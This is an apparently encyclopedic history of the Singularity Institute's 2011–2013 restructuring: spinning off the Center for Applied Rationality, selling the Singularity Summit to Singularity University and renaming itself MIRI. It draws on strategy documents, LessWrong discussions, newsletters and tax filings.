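# How the Singularity Institute spun off the Center for Applied Rationality, sold the Singularity Summit and became MIRI (2011–2013)

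## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and its plan to give up rationality training

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between August 2011 and January 2013 it gave up two of its programmes and changed its name. It moved its courses in reasoning into a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose name it announced in May 2012. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the Singularity brand to Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had co-founded. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

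In the strategy it published in August 2011, the Singularity Institute planned to hand over its rationality courses but keep and expand the Singularity Summit. It did not propose changing its name.

### Founding, mission and programmes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its purpose at the time was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That wording comes from Form 990, the financial return that US charities file each year. "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for advanced AI designed to have stable goals that are good for people.

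The wording of the institute's mission loosened over the years. In 2007 it added the aim of fostering a community of researchers, and in 2010 a clause about raising humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. By August 2011 its stated mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, which left open who would create it.

The worry behind all these versions was what the institute called an intelligence explosion. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can redesign themselves, and each improved version can design the next. This could quickly produce a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. The institute thought the outcome would depend on the goals programmers had given the system beforehand.

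By 2011 the institute did a good deal besides research on that problem. It had launched the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel in 2006 and had run it every year since. The conference now drew about 1,000 people to hear scientists and entrepreneurs talk about emerging technology. In February 2009 Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a website for essays and discussion about reasoning. By 2011 it had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over twenty cities. A Visiting Fellows programme brought promising people to the Bay Area for a few months at a time. In the summer of 2011 the institute also taught reasoning in person, at a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp.

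In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, asked the Singularity Institute's staff to list everything they were doing. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on confusing everyday subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas published in academia. The institute was also doing theoretical work, much of it on how a system could repeatedly rewrite its own source code while keeping the same overall goal. But the two best-paid staff members were putting much of their effort into projects that had no direct bearing on that question.

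All this cost roughly $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Karnofsky posted these figures as rough estimates. Later in 2011, a prospective donor with no tie to the institute reviewed its tax filings and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). The filings showed a surplus in every year since 2002 except 2008, but the reserves would not have covered a year's spending, and a few large gifts made up most of the revenue. In 2007, for example, three people gave a total of $323,000. Admission to the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging and taking sponsors, and by 2010 the event was bringing in more than it cost. The prospective donor thought that losing it would hurt the institute.

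### Why an organisation worried about AI taught reasoning

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, briefly explained why it had turned to rationality and then back to AI in a February 2013 comment on *The Singularity Wars* (JoshuaFox, 2013). He wrote that the institute's writing about high technology was not finding or creating enough people "capable of thinking about the future in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky switched to building a community around good thinking. The institute returned to AI once that community contained enough people who could follow the argument that human values are complex and that an AI pursuing a simplified version of them could produce a future nobody would want.

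Muehlhauser arrived only in 2011 and was describing earlier decisions, but older documents support his account. In April 2003, almost six years before LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He first produced a long series of online essays, known as the Sequences, which he completed in April 2009. In one LessWrong essay, *Rationality*, he described the institute as an extreme case of a cause that people need unusually clear thinking to appreciate. After "years of bogging down", he wrote, he had thrown up his hands and "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, and he meant that he had to produce the people he needed before he could recruit them.

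In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser gave two reasons why the subject demands rationality. First, most sciences correct their mistakes by experiment, but researchers can't test an intelligence explosion, so they have to make the right predictions beforehand, without experimental results to expose their biases. Second, supporters must get past several common false beliefs before they can see that there is a problem. Yudkowsky made a similar point to an interviewer in 2011. He said that an appeal to save the world through AI research will always lose to an appeal for sick kittens unless the audience has heard of things like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for a great many.

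The work on rationality seems to have helped the institute find people and money. Many of the Visiting Fellows first came across the institute through LessWrong. Yudkowsky was also publishing a story online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and Muehlhauser credited it with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the institute's 2011 summer fundraising drive. The outsider who examined the tax filings had first pledged to pay for somebody's place at a minicamp, and ended up deciding to give more. This evidence consists of the institute's own estimates and a few individual cases, and nobody had a figure for how much AI theory Yudkowsky would have produced in the same years.

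Some supporters had doubts about the rationality work. JoshuaFox had stumbled on the institute's website in 2005 and been persuaded by what it published on AI, and he had assumed that others would come the same way. Muehlhauser replied that many useful people had, "but not enough of them", and JoshuaFox conceded that the rationality work had done a much better job of bringing in good people. A LessWrong reader who saw the announcement of the boot camp objected that nothing in the description suggested its graduates would go on to work on AI, and suspected mission creep. The reader argued that later discoveries in physics came from other clever people who studied the physical world, not from people who studied how Einstein or Feynman thought and tried to copy the method. On this view, the institute should have been talking to neuroscientists and decision theorists, and did not need to train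 general-purpose reasoners first.

Yudkowsky's essay also bears on which organisation should run such training, although he was not proposing a new one. He did not expect all the rationalists he created to join his own project, and he was content with that. He argued that other causes, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, would also gain from clearer public thinking, so they could all share teaching material and get some benefit from each other's efforts. But people teaching rationality would have to be able to "temporarily shut up" about their own cause, even if they believed it was the best one. That is hard for a charity whose stated purpose is AI, and much easier for a separate organisation.

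### The strategic plan of August 2011

The institute released its first strategic plan on 26 August 2011 and invited comments from its supporters. Muehlhauser, then an intern, had spent more than a hundred hours on it with the rest of the organisation, and the board ratified it. (The archived announcement, MIRI's *Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), now carries the later name and a note that the plan is obsolete.)

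The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three core strategies:

1. Solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and other relevant fields.
2. Mobilise people, money and other resources for the mission.
3. Improve the way the organisation itself works.

Rationality training first comes up before these, in a survey of the institute's situation that lists three opportunities. The institute could be more open with donors and collaborators. It could "spin off rationality training to another organization", which would free it to focus on Friendly AI research. It could also build closer ties with people interested in humanism, critical thinking and "optimal philanthropy", the attempt to work out where charitable money does the most good.

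The matching action, listed first under the third strategy, is to encourage a new organisation to start teaching rationality much as the institute had that summer. The institute gave this organisation no name, budget, staff or starting date. The items that follow are administrative tasks, such as publishing a conflict-of-interest policy, finding five independent board members and arranging lines of credit for the months when payroll and the rent for event spaces fell due together. The institute was therefore treating the courses as an administrative matter, and it did not suggest that they had failed or cost too much.

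The institute proposed to hand over only one part of its rationality work, teaching the public general reasoning skills. Under the second strategy, it intended to cultivate LessWrong as a resource, recruit supporters there, keep publishing on the site and make the local meetups "more fun and more productive". It wanted more critical thinkers in the world at large because it needed them "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". Yudkowsky would finish the rationality books before returning to Friendly AI research. If yearly fundraising grew by $500,000, the institute also had in mind a two-week summer programme for young people who had done very well in mathematics or computing contests. The programme would teach decision theory and related research topics, with the aim of finding researchers.

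The plan keeps the Singularity Summit, unlike rationality training. Continuing it is the first item under the second strategy, because it was "beginning to yield a profit" while bringing the institute's message to more people. The Singularity Institute wanted corporate sponsors for the event and hoped to expand it abroad, perhaps to Australia, if it could do so profitably. It expected the conference to keep growing without extra funds, and made it one of four top priorities for 2011–2012. It also counted it as a benefit that a few speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, had gone on to produce work relevant to its mission. But if the institute's aim was to concentrate on Friendly AI research, a general technology conference was at least as far from that aim as rationality training was.

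### The question from LessWrong

When the institute posted the plan on LessWrong for comment, one reader asked why it would give up rationality training to focus on Friendly AI but keep the Summit. The plan did not explain this, and the reader warned that a suspicious person might guess that people inside the institute opposed the training but not the Summit.

Other readers suggested reasons for the split. One argued that improving human rationality was a different goal from the institute's own. Most people would never do anything connected with AI research, and the institute's donors expected their money to go to AI and related matters, in which this reader included the Summit. Separation would also protect the training, since many atheists and sceptics who might welcome lessons in reasoning regarded the singularity as another fringe belief. Another reader, who admitted to speculating, thought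 that rationality training, unlike a yearly conference, could grow large enough to crowd out the institute's other work. If all went well, every major city could one day have a self-supporting rationality programme. This reader thought that would be splendid, but that the training should be separated before it took up too much of the institute's attention.

The institute replied that the Summit might also leave at some point, but that moving rationality training out was a higher priority. People inside the institute generally agreed on this and were still working out how to do it. The first reader then explained that they only wanted the document to set out how the conference fitted the narrower mission when the courses did not, and had never proposed getting rid of the Summit. The institute had not really done that. Its plan justified the Summit on financial and publicity grounds, which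 would apply equally well to an organisation with a different purpose.

The plan persuaded at least one doubtful supporter to give another $500. The supporter had donated $500 in the previous winter's drive but had decided not to give again after reading GiveWell's interviews with the institute.

### Vassar, Muehlhauser and "Rationality Org"

Vassar had been president since February 2009 and signed the letter that opens the plan. Of the people in charge, he had the broadest idea of what the institute might become. The staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Vassar was interested in organising good thinkers to solve important problems "in the world beyond AI", and the Persistent Problems Group was to be an example. Six months later, the strategic plan did not include the group. By the end of the year Vassar was starting a personalised medicine company. He kept the title of president and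 kept making contacts for the institute, but he no longer took a salary, which Muehlhauser said was Vassar's idea.

Muehlhauser rose quickly from intern in April 2011 to researcher at the end of the summer and executive director in November. The board had ratified the plan to spin off the rationality training while Vassar was still running the organisation and Muehlhauser was an intern, so the change of director does not explain that part of the institute's narrowing. Muehlhauser drafted much of the plan, however, and later had to carry it out.

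He had reason to want more people doing research. His own promotion had taken him off the research team, and he estimated that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had written up. In the December 2011 video he also gave a reason for the spin-off besides focus. He said that many people did not see the connection between rationality and AI the way the institute did, and that with two organisations they could support either one without the other. The new organisation still had no name, and the staff called it "Rationality Org". Yudkowsky was working on it with a couple of others, and planned to return to AI full-time once it was running.

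## Rationality training becomes a separate nonprofit

When Muehlhauser talked about "Rationality Org" in December 2011, the organisation had already existed on paper for about five months. Its articles of incorporation, under the name Feynman Foundation, date from 18 July 2011, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Singularity Institute published its strategic plan more than five weeks after that date.

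The institute ran its minicamp from 28 May to 4 June and its Boot Camp from mid-June into August. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered that year to take on Yudkowsky's old problem of getting people to think clearly about AI risk. The organisers considered choosing the minicamp participants at random, so that they could later compare them with the people they had turned away. Instead, they took the 25 applicants they most wanted and noted which of the others had come closest. The mathematician Andrew Critch taught at a workshop on "rationality and social effectiveness" that the institute sponsored that summer. In *Rationality as a social movement*, he calls the workshop a hit and one of many events that led to CFAR.

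### Exercises instead of essays

In January 2012 the institute advertised on LessWrong for one or two full-time employees, as well as hourly contractors and volunteers, to help write a rationality curriculum. Until then it had mostly taught the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. In the advertisement, it compared this to learning baseball by reading about technique. It argued that students learn algebra by drilling one rule at a time, and that in a world with only essays on algebra, an ordinary student with a book of exercises might outdo the experts. It wanted help writing "that first textbook" for rationality.

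It called each unit a "kata", after the set drills of martial arts. To make one, somebody had to pick a skill, invent exercises that forced people to use it, and write many examples of each. The team then had to turn the material into a 90-minute session, try it on people new to the subject, make large changes and try it again. Only one session was complete. It covered the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of sticking with something because of time or money already spent. Participants did as many short exercises as they could in three minutes, then paired up to look for examples of the fallacy in their own past and probable future. The organisers were aiming the first version at Silicon Valley startup people and did not assume they had read LessWrong.

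The job paid $3,000 a month, which the institute described as its standard rate, with the promise of much more if the new organisation took off. The new employee would report to Salamon and at first might also work with Yudkowsky on inventing exercises. Salamon earned the same rate, $36,000 a year, while Vassar earned $60,000 and Yudkowsky $80,000, according to the institute's interview with GiveWell (2011). One reader thought the skills were worth three or four times as much. The organisers replied that they needed help at once, had no budget, and knew from experience that some skilled people would work for that much.

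Several readers also disliked the working name because "Org" reminded them of Scientology's Sea Org. The organisers agreed to drop it, and by the spring the institute was calling the project "Rationality Group".

### The dispute over measurement

A more serious objection was that the organisers had no way to tell whether their teaching worked. One reader recalled that the organisers used to think they needed a test of rationality skills before starting on exercises, and asked what had changed their minds. The reader also asked how they would avoid "epistemic viciousness", a phrase for what happens in martial arts schools where nobody tries the techniques in a real fight.

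Salamon replied that she wanted such measures too. She and some of the 2011 campers had worked on them over the summer, and the work was continuing slowly. But she argued that creating exercises did not make the lack of measures worse. The Sequences already taught some thinking skills without such measures, she said, much as a dance class had improved her dancing without anyone scoring it. She also reported that when she tried the sunk cost unit on newcomers, they began noticing examples in their own lives.

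The critic answered that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same, and that people taught to notice "post-colonial alienation or intelligent design" would also get better at noticing those. When the organisers asked how to proceed, the answer was that their first full-time employee should start by building measures better than intuition.

Another reader defended the exercises, arguing that sunk costs have a fairly exact definition, so a teacher can check whether students have learned to spot them. It is harder to test whether spotting them does people any good. The defense is a fair answer to the comparison with gurus, but even the easier test needed care. One booklet described a woman who had left her job and moved to New York to be with a boyfriend who now bored her, and marked her as committing the sunk cost fallacy. A reader pointed out that the question mentioned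 the move only as background and never suggested that she was staying because of it.

Salamon's case for going ahead was reasonable for a group with one finished lesson. But it meant the organisers would judge their early lessons mainly by what participants told them.

### The name, the founders and the purpose

The project's final name, the Center for Applied Rationality, became public on 8 May 2012 in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). The corporation changed its legal name from Feynman Foundation on 10 July.

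Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, and CFAR's own account, quoted by Leo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, both name Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith (called Valentine in CFAR's account) and Critch as the co-founders. Critch dates the founding to between 2011 and 2012, and CFAR dates it to 2012. Salamon became executive director, Galef president and Smith chief financial officer.

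Yudkowsky is not on either list, although he helped start the work. He designed exercises with Salamon, and in March 2012 he posted a request on LessWrong for new ones, for which the group offered prizes. He later wrote *Center for Applied Rationality*, an appeal for donations and volunteers for CFAR, on the website of his Harry Potter story. In it he said that CFAR neither employed nor paid him, but he considered its project "a top priority for the human species". By July 2012 he had put his rationality books on hold and was planning a series of articles on open problems in Friendly AI.

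The institute set out CFAR's purpose in its July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012). CFAR would turn decades of cognitive science research into techniques for reasoning and deciding better, and teach them to adults and "exceptional youth". It hoped to build a community of tens of thousands of people. It also promised to run randomised controlled trials on how rationality affects people's lives in the long run, and to use the results to improve its teaching.

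The mission statement on CFAR's 2013 tax return is narrower, committing CFAR to teach people who showed promise of using its tools "to philanthropic ends". Neither version mentions AI, which fits Muehlhauser's argument for having two organisations that people could support separately.

### The workshops of 2012

CFAR's team ran three minicamps for adults in 2012, on 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July. Salamon later recalled that these first minicamps included a class or two on AI safety, which the team then dropped from the official programme. AI safety remained a large part of her own motivation, though she did not think the same was true of Galef and some of the others.

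From 6 to 13 August a free camp for mathematically gifted high-school students met at the University of California, Berkeley. This was the first Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). Paul Christiano, a research associate of the institute and one of the main organisers, described the content as a roughly even mix of LessWrong-style rationality and the technical foundations of probabilistic reasoning. The institute and CFAR both sponsored it, and the institute had its own reason to. It saw the camp as a way to find young mathematicians who might be useful to its research, much like the summer programme it had sketched in its 2011 plan. (CFAR's 2013 tax return describes that year's SPARC as a "first pass". Possibly CFAR meant that it was the first one it had run by itself.)

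In November CFAR held one more workshop, a three-day course called Rationality for Entrepreneurs.

### The trial and its results

CFAR ran a very small randomised trial on the summer 2012 minicamps. It admitted 15 applicants at random and used 17 others as controls. Both groups filled in surveys beforehand and again about a year later, and asked friends to fill in surveys about them. CFAR also interviewed the applicants on intellectual topics and had the answers scored for the quality of their reasoning. This was the part of the trial that came closest to the direct measure of rationality that the LessWrong critic had asked for, but the scores proved unreliable, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews.

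CFAR summarised the results in December 2013. A year after the minicamps, participants' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly gone up. The two statistically significant improvements were in how participants rated their own ability to handle stress (p = 0.002) and solve problems (p = 0.007). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the minicamps had no effect.

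The trial is weak evidence either way. With groups of 15 and 17, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for a short course. The trial could easily have missed a real but moderate gain in happiness. The two positive results are also weaker than they look, because CFAR asked many questions and some were likely to come out positive by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Under that rule, the stress result would remain significant with up to 25 comparisons, and the problem-solving result with only up to seven.

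CFAR told a prospective donor that it had expected the trial to reveal little and had mainly wanted to find hypotheses worth testing more carefully. It was slow to publish the details, which it had promised to post on its blog "soon". Around the end of 2014, a critic complained that CFAR's website still advertised randomised trials although CFAR had published no paper on them. Salamon agreed that the page was out of date and that CFAR should not be making the claim. A year later, a CFAR researcher said that failing to write up the 2012 results had been a mistake.

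CFAR's next large study, the *2015 Longitudinal Study*, did not use a control group either. It explains that a randomised design would have been expensive, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. CFAR instead surveyed 135 participants before and after their workshops, and the improvements it found were all smaller than half a standard deviation. The 2012 trial would probably have missed effects of that size.

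### When CFAR became independent

Accounts of the spin-off give different dates, partly because it happened in stages. According to Timelines Wiki, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approved CFAR as a 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts, on 26 July 2011. But the institute told its supporters in July 2012 that CFAR had received this status "recently". The IRS is unlikely to have approved a charity eight days after its articles of incorporation were drawn up. It often backdates an exemption to the day of incorporation, so the exemption probably took effect on the 2011 date and the IRS probably made its decision in 2012.

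A Wikipedia article that Daily Quiddity (2013) copied dates the spin-off to the middle of 2012. That fits the tax approval, the legal renaming and the launch of CFAR's website, but the institute did not yet consider the separation complete. In July it expected CFAR to leave "later this year". MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described CFAR as still spinning off and called it "our sponsored organization". MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called it a "sister organization", and MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), posted on 6 December, called it "now-separate". At the end of December 2013, CFAR said it had been financially and legally independent for just over a year, which also puts the separation in late 2012.

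The tax filings also point to late 2012. The figures below come from CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 and from the *Center For Applied Rationality* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $70,493 | $346,064 |
| Workshop and programme fees | $20,000 | $214,544 |
| Total revenue | $90,493 | $560,681 |
| Salaries and benefits | none reported | $304,644 |
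| Total expenses | $3,219 | $644,478 |
| Surplus or deficit | $87,274 | −$83,797 |
| Net assets at year end | $87,524 | $3,727 |

CFAR's 2012 expenses would have paid one employee for about a month at the advertised rate. Yet that year its team ran three minicamps, helped to run SPARC and held the November workshop. Someone else must have paid for most of this, probably the Singularity Institute. Salamon recalled that the group was still legally part of the institute when it ran the first minicamps, and CFAR later said that the minicamps had not earned enough to cover room and board, let alone staff time. However, none of these sources shows a payment from the institute for the minicamps. Some bills from late 2012 may also appear in the next year's accounts, because in its 2013 return CFAR counted expenses when it paid them.

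CFAR said that in October 2012 it had "no money and little visible means of obtaining more". If that is right, nearly all of the $90,493 arrived in the last three months of the year. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that CFAR would soon hold its own fundraiser.

MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) said that CFAR was "running entirely from its own funding", but this had been true for a few months at most. CFAR's savings would have covered about seven weeks of its 2013 spending. The filings do support the claim for 2013 itself. CFAR now paid its own staff, including $42,000 each to Salamon, Galef and Smith, and declared that it was not related to any other tax-exempt organisation. But its unpaid treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, had also been the institute's treasurer in July 2012.

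CFAR raised $166,000 in a drive at the start of 2013 and ran seven workshops that year. It said the workshops more than covered their direct costs, but they did not bring in enough to cover its other expenses. It chose to run SPARC again, at a direct cost of about $50,000, knowing that this would use up its money by the end of the year. On 31 December it held $33,727, of which $30,000 was a loan due the following March.

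## The sale of the Singularity Summit and the change of name

Unlike CFAR's departure, the sale of the Singularity Summit was not part of the August 2011 plan, which had made the conference one of the institute's top priorities. Singularity University (SU) offered to buy the Summit a few months after the plan came out, and the two organisations closed the deal in December 2012. The deal also required the institute to change its name.

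### The last Summit under the institute

The institute held its final Summit on 13–14 October 2012 at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco. A two-day ticket cost $635 in early August, and the price was due to rise again on the 15th, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). The speakers included Kurzweil, the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, the animal scientist Temple Grandin and the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Among the speakers closer to the institute, Galef talked about human irrationality and what CFAR hoped to do about it, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, combined the intelligence explosion with the multiverse and the idea that we live in a simulation.

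The Summit brought the institute publicity. The institute's 2011 plan listed *TIME*, NPR, *Wired* and *The New York Times* among the outlets that had covered the event. JoshuaFox thought that publicity was the Summit's real use. Well-known people lent the institute some credibility by agreeing to appear, whatever they thought of its views. He considered the conference itself off-topic, because speakers talked about any advanced technology that interested them and even the institute's own representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion.

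The Summit also brought in money. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which gives figures from the charity's tax returns, lists programme revenue of $158,891 for 2010, $282,134 for 2011 and $295,086 for 2012. In 2013, when there was no Summit, it was $1,203. Most of the earlier revenue was probably from Summit tickets, although some may have come from the rationality camps. Programme revenue made up 30% of the institute's income in 2011, before the cost of the event. However, the institute would not have lost all of this by giving up the Summit. Muehlhauser wrote in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) that some supporters had bought a ticket instead of donating, or had donated less because they had bought one.

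### Two organisations with "Singularity" in their names

Singularity University (SU) opened in 2009 at NASA Research Park, south of San Francisco. Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, got the idea from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. The first programme lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000. SU was not an accredited university, and it taught executives and officials as well as graduate students. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University* described a class of about 80 people, including Defense Department leaders and Fortune 500 executives, taking a $12,000 crash course in new technologies.

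The Singularity Institute did research and sought support for it, while Singularity University (SU) sold courses. They also meant different things by "singularity". Yudkowsky used the word mainly for an intelligence explosion, and Kurzweil for the speeding up of technological change in general. The institute's worry about an intelligence explosion gave it reason to be wary of some new technology. SU wanted its students to use new technology, an attitude Yudkowsky called "technoyay".

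JoshuaFox went further and argued that SU had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because Kurzweil wrote about a transformed human condition around the 2040s, while SU mostly taught about the next generation of gadgets. Muehlhauser replied that SU would certainly dispute this. He wrote that Kurzweil's singularity includes the acceleration leading up to the transformation, and that SU was preparing people to contribute to that.

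The Singularity Institute and SU were easy to confuse, especially as Kurzweil had a part in both. He had helped to start the Summit and was SU's chancellor. He had also been on the institute's board for some years up to 2010, though Muehlhauser gathered from the minutes that Kurzweil had not known this for most of that time because of a miscommunication. One LessWrong reader reported that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute in the pub, people who had heard the word before answered "ah, Kurzweil!" Another commenter said that almost every journalist they had spoken to confused the two organisations.

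### The agreement

MIRI told its supporters in January 2013 that SU had first approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011. The institute agreed to negotiate in mid-2012. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute decided at the same time to do less outreach if the deal went through. If SU had not bought the Summit, the institute would have kept running it. So the institute decided it could do without the Summit when it already had an offer, rather than looking for a buyer after concluding that the conference conflicted with its mission.

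The two organisations announced the sale on 6 December 2012. According to the press release from Singularity University (2012), SU acquired the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would continue under a name it had yet to choose and help produce the Summit "in some succeeding years". The institute had started using singularity.org only in July, about the time it entered the negotiations.

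SU's chief executive, Rob Nail, said the conference would enrich SU's teaching and expand its international network. SU planned a larger Summit organised around the subjects it already taught: AI and robotics, energy, biotechnology, medicine, computer networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. This broader programme would take the conference further from the institute's concerns.

In the same release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the institute would change its name "so that there is no future confusion" between the two organisations. He said the money from SU would help the institute expand its technical research, for which it wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In the January newsletter he credited Vassar with building a conference that somebody wanted to buy, and called the sale "the non-profit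 equivalent of a successful exit". For a startup, an exit is when the founders or investors sell what they have built.

### The price and the Friendly AI fund

Neither organisation gave a price when it announced the sale. Muehlhauser called the proceeds "a sizable chunk of funding", and the tax figures give a rough idea of the amount. ProPublica's data lists the institute's income from sales of assets as zero in 2010 and 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, without identifying the assets. The figure is negative in some later years, so it must record gains and losses rather than sale prices. But the institute had built the Summit itself and probably carried it in its books at little or nothing, so the gain on it would be close to the price.

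Sales of XRP, a cryptocurrency, may also have added to the 2013 figure. In the year from March 2013, the programmer Jed McCaleb gave MIRI XRP that it valued at $525,000. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of it for about $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it, so MIRI gained about $96,000. Even if MIRI made all these sales in 2013, about $270,000 of that year's figure must have come from something else.

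If SU paid in two instalments and MIRI made no other large gains, the price was between $600,000 and $700,000, which would be a little more than twice the institute's programme revenue for 2012. The estimate would be too high if MIRI also had other gains, such as on donated shares.

The institute put most of the money from the sale into a separate fund, but did not specify how much or what it would do with the rest. In its December 2012 newsletter, it described the fund as being for a "Friendly AI team", which did not yet exist, and it told donors that the fund would not pay for daily operations or other programmes. It had a practical reason to stress this, because it opened its winter fundraising drive the same day it announced the sale, and donors might otherwise have supposed that it no longer needed their money.

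### What became of the Summit

SU did not hold a Singularity Summit in 2013. In early 2014, MIRI still expected to co-produce the event for "the next couple years" and thought this would take it little effort, but SU controlled the schedule and had not set a date. There is no sign that the co-production took place. In August 2017, Singularity University (2017) announced a three-day Global Summit in San Francisco and expected 1,500 participants. It called this its second annual Global Summit, so it was not counting the institute's conferences. The planned topics included AI, virtual reality, blockchain, robotics and health care, much like the broad technology conference that SU had planned in 2012.

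The institute also lost two of its staff. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had organised the Summit since 2010. She left at the end of 2012 because of the sale and her move to Michigan. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the sale and to changes in how MIRI communicated with the public.

MIRI also lost its large audiences. In 2013 Muehlhauser and colleagues gave a few talks about controlling superintelligent AI, to groups that he estimated from memory at 15 to 50 people. MIRI held two events in the Bay Area, which drew about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of the organisation. It invited several major journalists to each, but neither event led to a major press story.

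A later survey suggests that MIRI did not lose its main source of large donors when it sold the Summit. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's essays and four named his Harry Potter story, so the Summit can have introduced at most ten or so of them to MIRI. These figures exclude people who had stopped giving when MIRI turned to research, and they do not show how many donors first read an essay and were later persuaded by the conference.

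### Choosing "MIRI"

The institute announced on 30 January 2013 that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its agreement with SU meant it had to change its name, but did not dictate the new one. MIRI said it chose the name after "much discussion and market research". It expected the objection that the name did not describe its work in any detail, and replied that this was an advantage. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general.

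MIRI did not report how many researchers it had asked, but their answers mattered because it was about to recruit mathematicians, many of whom would have to explain to colleagues where they worked. MIRI also pointed out that universities and independent research organisations tend to choose general names. It listed the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study, and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT.

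The remaining reasons were that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and that it reflected "our shifting priorities toward more technical research". This last reason fits a little awkwardly with the market researchers' advice to choose a name that could survive a change of activities, because MIRI was also presenting the name as a sign of such a change. The word "research" partly reconciles the two, since it suggests what kind of work MIRI would do without tying it to a particular problem. The mission sentence was unchanged from 2011.

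MIRI had tried and failed to get miri.org, so it moved its website to intelligence.org. By the time it sent its March newsletter, the new site was running and the old email addresses had stopped working. After launching that month, the site averaged 28,613 monthly visitors in 2013, about twice as many as singularity.org had drawn.

### Reactions

Larks, a donor who commented on JoshuaFox's history of the two organisations, was "delighted" that the institute had got rid of the Summit and expected to give more than if it had kept the conference. Larks found it bizarre that the institute had been giving stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and thought it should generally spin off anything outside its core work. But speakers who already agreed with the institute would have drawn a much smaller crowd, and a few outsiders, such as Chalmers, had taken up its subject after speaking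 at the Summit.

JoshuaFox was also pleased. He had half expected a squabble over the name, but SU had paid for it. The sale reminded both him and Larks of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if people can easily bargain over a right, it will end up with whoever values it most.

He liked the new name too, partly for a reason that MIRI had not given. "Artificial intelligence" had gotten a bad reputation when funding and interest collapsed around 1990. He recalled that a software company he had worked for avoided the term even in private, although one of its founders had a master's degree in the subject. "Machine intelligence" had less of this stigma, so the institute had dropped two embarrassing terms, "Singularity" and "artificial intelligence".

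His one reservation was that the name was "perhaps too broad" and could serve for any group doing AI research. MIRI wanted to make an intelligence explosion less likely to go badly and was not eager for anyone to build intelligent machines soon, but someone who saw only its name could reasonably have concluded that it was trying to build them as fast as it could. MIRI's university examples do not fully address this concern, because a laboratory at Stanford or MIT has a general name to cover many groups with different aims, while MIRI was a small charity with a single aim.

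## The reasons given, the money and what followed

The institute explained its change of direction to donors on 6 December 2012, the day it announced the sale of the Summit. In the appeal, still on MIRI's website, it wrote that it had spent twelve years mostly on movement-building, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, because it needed supporters and a pool of people who might one day do its unusual kind of research. It now judged that it had enough of both, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It said that many qualified researchers were available to hire if donors gave it the money, and that it would therefore spend a much larger share of its funds on research in 2013.

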